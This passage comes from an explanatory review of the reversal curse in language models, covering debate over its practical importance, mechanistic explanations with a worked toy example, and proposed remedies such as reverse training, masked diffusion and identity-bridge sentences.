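Betker compared the question about Pfeiffer's son to asking a stranger somewhere in the world the same thing. He also often finds that he can picture a face when given the name but can't recall the name when shown the face.

This explains the celebrity results fairly well, but rarity alone can't explain Experiment 1, where the invented names and descriptions were equally unfamiliar and the models failed whichever came first in training. Betker and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* both treat the curse as a problem of recall. However, Betker thinks the model never stored an answer to the question about Pfeiffer's son, whereas on the 2026 paper's view it may well have stored one that it can't retrieve.

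### Does it matter in practice?

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, asked in the comments on Berglund and colleagues' post why anyone should care. He argued that if a model falls short of a logical ideal but does no worse at useful tasks, the ideal may be the problem. He said hardly anyone wants to know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and if people did start asking, the answer would appear in the training text and models would learn it. He also thought that storing every relation in both directions might be a waste, since many relations don't reverse. He allowed that trivia questions could be an exception but didn't think they mattered much.

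One reader had seen what looked like the same problem in ordinary use. ChatGPT said that the physicist Ed Witten never won a Fields Medal, a major prize in mathematics, but then included him when asked who won it in 1990. The Wikipedia test now gives a rough estimate of the effect on factual questions, about nine points for GPT-5 without thinking. Branwen could fairly reply that these questions are trivia too.

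Evans agreed with much of Branwen's argument, including the point that facts people care about tend to appear in both orders. But he thought the argument failed for new research, because a recent or underrated finding may be important and still appear in very little text, perhaps in only one order. He also gave an example that doesn't involve reversal, in which the results of many tosses of one coin are scattered across different documents and a model might need to infer that the coin is biased.

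A reader called Sune had the opposite worry, that publishing the result would do more to make models powerful than to make them safe. A co-author, whose account is now anonymous, replied that the research was worth publishing because it helps people understand how models differ from humans. The co-author didn't expect it to speed up progress much, because nobody had noticed the problem before, many facts appear in both orders anyway, and developers could already have switched to bidirectional models, which probably don't have the problem. This view of how much the curse matters in practice was close to Branwen's.

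## Why reversal fails and what makes it work

Berglund and colleagues left the cause of the reversal curse mostly to later work, but they sketched an explanation. Training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. It would be useful for the same update to add information about A to the representation of B, since a later prompt might start with B. But the update is "myopic", meaning that it depends on how well the model predicted B from A, not on whether the model will later have to predict A from B.

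Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, described the mechanism as a one-way lookup table from names in the input to names in the output. In his account, when a model completes "Tom Cruise's mother is", early layers copy "Tom" to the position of "Cruise", where a neuron responds to the combination and makes "Mary", "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" more likely in turn. The reverse question needs a neuron that responds to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and makes "Tom" more likely. Training on the forward sentence does not create this separate entry in the table.

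### A worked example

A toy model, invented here as an illustration, shows the same thing in numbers. It has three entities, A, B and C, and a 3 × 3 weight matrix, W. Each input is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the place of one entity and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying W by it selects that entity's column. The three numbers in that column are the scores for A, B and C as the next entity. Softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. W starts at zero, so every probability starts at 1/3.

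Now train the model once on "A, then B". The loss is −log P(B | A), and its gradient with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer:

(1/3, 1/3, 1/3) − (0, 1, 0) = (1/3, −2/3, 1/3)

A gradient step of size 1 subtracts this from column A, which becomes (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). The forward probability rises from 0.33 to

P(B | A) = e^(2/3) / (e^(2/3) + 2e^(−1/3)) ≈ 0.58

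Column B stays at zero because B was never the input. P(A | B) and P(C | B) are therefore both still 0.33, so the right answer is no more likely than a wrong one, as in Berglund and colleagues' log-probability test. Further steps would push P(B | A) towards 1 without changing column B.

The example assumes that the entities' input codes don't overlap and that each entity has separate codes as an input and as an output. Overlap alone wouldn't help, because if B's input code partly resembled A's, the step would raise the score of B itself after B and lower the scores of A and C equally. Using the same code for input and output could help. If each entity had a single vector for both, and the score of a pair were the dot product of their vectors, the score from A to B would always equal the score from B to A.

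### Evidence from pretraining

Berglund and colleagues studied fine-tuning, but two other groups found the effect in pretraining at about the same time. Grosse and colleagues (2023) studied models with up to 52 billion parameters using influence functions, which estimate how much a training text changes the probability of a given output. When a model produced B after A, texts with A before B had far more influence than texts with B first. The B-first texts seemed to help only by making B more likely in general, as Andrew Mayne's training may have done for Tom Cruise's name. Similarly, when models translated from English to Mandarin, examples with the Mandarin first had far less influence. The method relies on several approximations, and outsiders can't check the results because the models are private.

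Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's full name. The models failed to recover names from the biographical details. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, repeated the test, but added questions to the training data that asked for the names of half of the people. For the other half, an ordinary model recovered 0.0% of full names, even when the question gave all six details from the biography. Fine-tuning can't explain this failure, because the model learned the facts and the questions together from the start.

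### A proof for one layer

The worked example covers one training step. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* contains a theorem about where training ends up for a one-layer transformer that reads an entity and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and scores every possible answer. The researchers fixed the attention so that both inputs count equally. They also made the code for the reverse relation the exact negative of the code for the forward one, so the model already represents "wife" and "husband" as opposites when training starts.

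The model's weights are the product of two matrices. Under the theorem's conditions, gradient descent on such a product tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm that still fits the training data. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and minimising it favours matrices with a simple structure. If the training data contain only forward facts and there is a single best solution, the model gives the right answer to a reverse question the same score as every other candidate, despite the built-in opposition between the two relations. This agrees with the results for GPT-3, although a one-layer model with fixed attention is much simpler than GPT-3.

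### Training in both directions

The first remedies made models predict earlier words from later ones. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GLM on the invented celebrities from Experiment 1. GLM can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. It recovered no names from descriptions after next-token training, but most of them after fill-in-the-blank training. Since the model and the facts were the same, the difference must have come from the training objective.

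They then adapted Llama with a method called BICO. During training, each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and the model fills in 15% of the text that has been hidden. Afterwards, it generates text from left to right as usual.

Golovneva and colleagues kept next-token prediction but trained their models on each text in both normal and reverse order. Reversing the words turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so the model learns to produce the name backwards. In an artificial task, reversing words worked for 95.8% of two-word names but only 2.0% of five-word names. They got better results by keeping names intact, or by cutting the text into random segments and reversing only the order of the segments.

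The table gives the share of names that models recovered from descriptions after training on name-first facts. Golovneva and colleagues scored more leniently, counting an answer as correct if the name appeared anywhere in its first 64 tokens.

| Model | Change to training | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Filling in blanks | 0.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion | Filling in blanks | 0.0% | 74.0% |
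| Llama, 7 billion | BICO | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| Llama, 13 billion | BICO | 0.0% | 71.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | Reversed segments | 0.0% | 99.0% |

Description-first facts were harder to reverse. BICO made the right description more likely when the prompt gave the name, but it hardly changed the number of exact answers. Lv and colleagues suggest this is because models learn in pretraining that many descriptions can fit one person. Training on reversed segments raised accuracy on these facts from 4% to 70%.

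Golovneva and colleagues also pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters. One model was trained on a trillion tokens forwards and the same trillion in reverse, with names kept intact in 5% of the reversed text. Given a celebrity's parent and ten attempts, it named the celebrity 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for an ordinary model trained on two trillion tokens forwards. Its average score on standard benchmarks was slightly lower, at 47.6 against 49.4. These models were small and did poorly on the celebrity questions in either direction, so the result is weak evidence of how much a large model would gain.

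In the biography test, reverse training with names kept intact raised the model's accuracy at recalling full names from 0% to 99% when the question gave all six details. When the question gave only the birth date, accuracy stayed near zero. The name comes after all the other details in the reversed text, so the model apparently learned to predict it from all of them together. Recalling the name from a single detail requires a different association, which the reversed text did not train.

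### Solving the problem or sidestepping it

People have disagreed since 2023 about whether training on reversed text counts as a solution. One reader of Berglund and colleagues' forum post argued that left-to-right prediction is only a design choice and that predicting earlier words is just as legitimate. Another expected reversed text to work but compared it to adding "B is A" to the training data, which would produce the right answers without explaining why "A is B" doesn't generalise.

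Wang and Sun (2025) take the second view in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, objecting that the model still doesn't store the two directions as one piece of knowledge after such training. Golovneva and colleagues treat reversed text as a second language for the model to learn. Their method is more practical than writing out "B is A" for every fact because it needs no list of facts or reversible relations.

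A developer who wants a model to answer reverse questions can reasonably call reverse training a solution, but it sidesteps the question of whether a model can infer the reverse. In the worked example, reverse training would mean training on "B, then A", which fills in column B directly.

### Names and concepts

To find a model that could infer the missing direction, Wang and Sun gave each entity and relation its own learned vector instead of a written name. They then trained an ordinary transformer on six pairs of opposite relations, with both directions for one group of entities and only one direction for another. On the missing directions, its mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the model's depth and the number of entities. This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a perfect score is 1.

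When the researchers gave each entity a two-token name instead, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0.0%. Using the same token vectors for input and output made no difference. This second result doesn't contradict the worked example, because a real transformer has many layers between the input and output vectors.

Wang and Sun conjecture that the model fails to connect the entity it reads, which it represents in its lower layers, with the same entity as an answer, which it represents in its upper layers. They regard this as a case of the binding problem, the question in cognitive science of how a brain or network combines scattered information into one concept. A second difficulty is that similar names activate some of the same neurons, so learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another. For two concepts *a* and *b*, a training step of size η changes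 *a* by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

Here L is the loss, and α and β are the neuron activations that produce *a* and *b*. The first term is the correction meant for *a*. The second is part of the correction meant for *b*, and it grows with the overlap between α and β.

Wang and Sun tested the first conjecture by building a model that predicts the representation of the next concept instead of its name. The model could reverse facts, though it did worse as they added layers or let more entities share a name. Adding memory layers that give each name its own storage improved the results considerably. Those layers didn't help a standard transformer, which suggests that the mismatch between reading and answering is the main obstacle. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their design depends on knowing in advance where the concepts are and on each name belonging to one concept. Ordinary text doesn't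 guarantee either condition.

### One memory or two

Masked diffusion models, an alternative to autoregressive models, generate text by filling in hidden tokens in any order. They suffer much less from the reversal curse, and training on hidden tokens only partly explains why. If training hides A in "A is B", the model learns to predict A from a B on its right, but the reverse question puts B on the left.

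*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains how learning from forward training carries over to the reverse question. In its one-layer model, B's contribution to the score for A is α × Y(A, B), where α is the blank's attention to B and Y(A, B) is the stored strength of the link from B to A. With the position codes that most current models use, moving B changes α but not Y(A, B). Forward training strengthens the stored link, and the model can use it to answer the reverse question if α is large enough.

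Small one-layer models that had seen each pair of tokens in only one order reached a reverse accuracy of 34% to 56%, while an autoregressive model scored zero. When the researchers changed only the position codes, reverse accuracy fell to between 12% and 28% with codes that add position to the stored content, and rose above 99% with codes that add only a distance term to the attention scores. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in one-layer models. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, fine-tuning on facts about parents and children steadily raised the probability of the right reverse answer, but that probability stayed below the forward one.

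Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether successful reversal means that a model stores a fact only once. They trained BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words, and Gemma 3, an autoregressive model. For Gemma 3, they placed a copy of each text with words hidden before the full text. In reverse, BERT scored 86.4% on the invented celebrities and Gemma 3 scored 45.0%. When the researchers stopped hiding the first item in each forward fact, so that the models never had to restore it from the second, both scored zero. Similarly, in the forward direction, a model with BERT-style training couldn't produce B when given A if B appeared in every training example but the model never had to predict it.

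Inside both models, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted one set of activations from the other and trained a linear classifier to recognise the difference. In Gemma, the classifier couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. In BERT, it mainly confused a fact and its reverse with two facts about the same entity. The researchers conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries, though they allow that a nonlinear connection might exist.

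This result is compatible with the shared storage in Jeon and colleagues' theory. In that theory, the model uses Y(A, B) to answer every question from B to A, wherever B appears in the sentence. It uses a different number, Y(B, A), for questions from A to B. Training on hidden words can strengthen both numbers, so a model may answer in both directions and still have two separate entries.

Studies also disagree on whether models like BERT escape the reversal curse. Golovneva and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which such models did not. Coda-Forno and colleagues gave BERT many other facts in both directions, which may have helped, but the studies also used different data. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results also conflict with Wang and Sun's success at the level of concepts. In their simplest test, each entity was a single token and the model trained on nearly 40,000 sequences, almost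 all from facts shown in both directions, yet next-token prediction still scored near zero on the missing directions. Wang and Sun used more entities, trained for three million steps and reported the best result during training. Any of these differences could matter, so giving each entity one symbol may not be enough.

### The identity bridge

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* proposes adding training sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". Another small example shows why this could help. Suppose Bob is Alice's husband, and training has set the links from Alice to Bob, from Alice to herself and from Bob to himself to 1, but left the link from Bob to Alice free. The 2 × 2 matrix of links has a nuclear norm of about 2.24 if the free link is 0 and 2 if it is 1, so the solution with the smallest norm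 includes the reverse fact. Without the two identity links, adding the reverse link would instead raise the norm from 1 to 2. The paper proves in its second theorem that, with identity facts in the training data, the one-layer model scores the right reverse answer above all others.

The method is less reliable in a real language model. On the 100 invented couples, the billion-parameter Llama reached about 50% in reverse, up from zero. The method failed with the plain sentence about Alice's name but worked with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", with the forward fact repeated six times. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers and 10% when they were three tokens long, which fits Wang and Sun's view that written names are a large part of the difficulty.

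The sentence that worked trains the model to get from a description of Bob to Alice, because "Alice's husband" refers to Bob. That makes it much closer to a reverse fact than "The name of Alice is Alice". The researchers say that they broke the curse without reversing the training data, which is true in the sense that Bob's name never comes before Alice's. The result agrees with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model has to practise predicting the first item, but the failure of "The name of Alice is Alice" shows that such practice isn't always enough.

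### Guessing and checking

A model can also find a reverse answer without any link from B to A. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, researchers taught Gemini 2.5 Flash facts about invented celebrities and then trained it to think before answering. They started with a few worked examples from another model and continued with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The names in the final test never appeared as answers to reverse questions during training.

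For one question, the model had to name the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It listed names one at a time, recalled what it had learned about each person and rejected those who didn't fit, such as Cassidy Hammond, an architect. Each check started with a name and retrieved a description, as Lin and colleagues proposed for their multiple-choice questions, but here the model had to generate the options itself.

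Ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. Thinking did clearly better, but its single-attempt accuracy was low, well below that of a model with all the facts in its prompt. The model has to come up with the right name before it can check that name, and it often made mistakes when checking. The researchers had also made the search easier by training the model to produce random names from the list of 120.

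Thinking worked much better when the model could reach the answer through other facts. On a separate set of invented categories, it came close to in-context performance on questions that required combining two facts. It also helped with categories that the model hadn't been trained to think about, whereas the usual alternative, adding inferred facts to the training data, gave no benefit on those categories. The need for related facts may explain why thinking closes most of the gap for deployed models on Wikipedia questions but not on isolated facts about invented celebrities.
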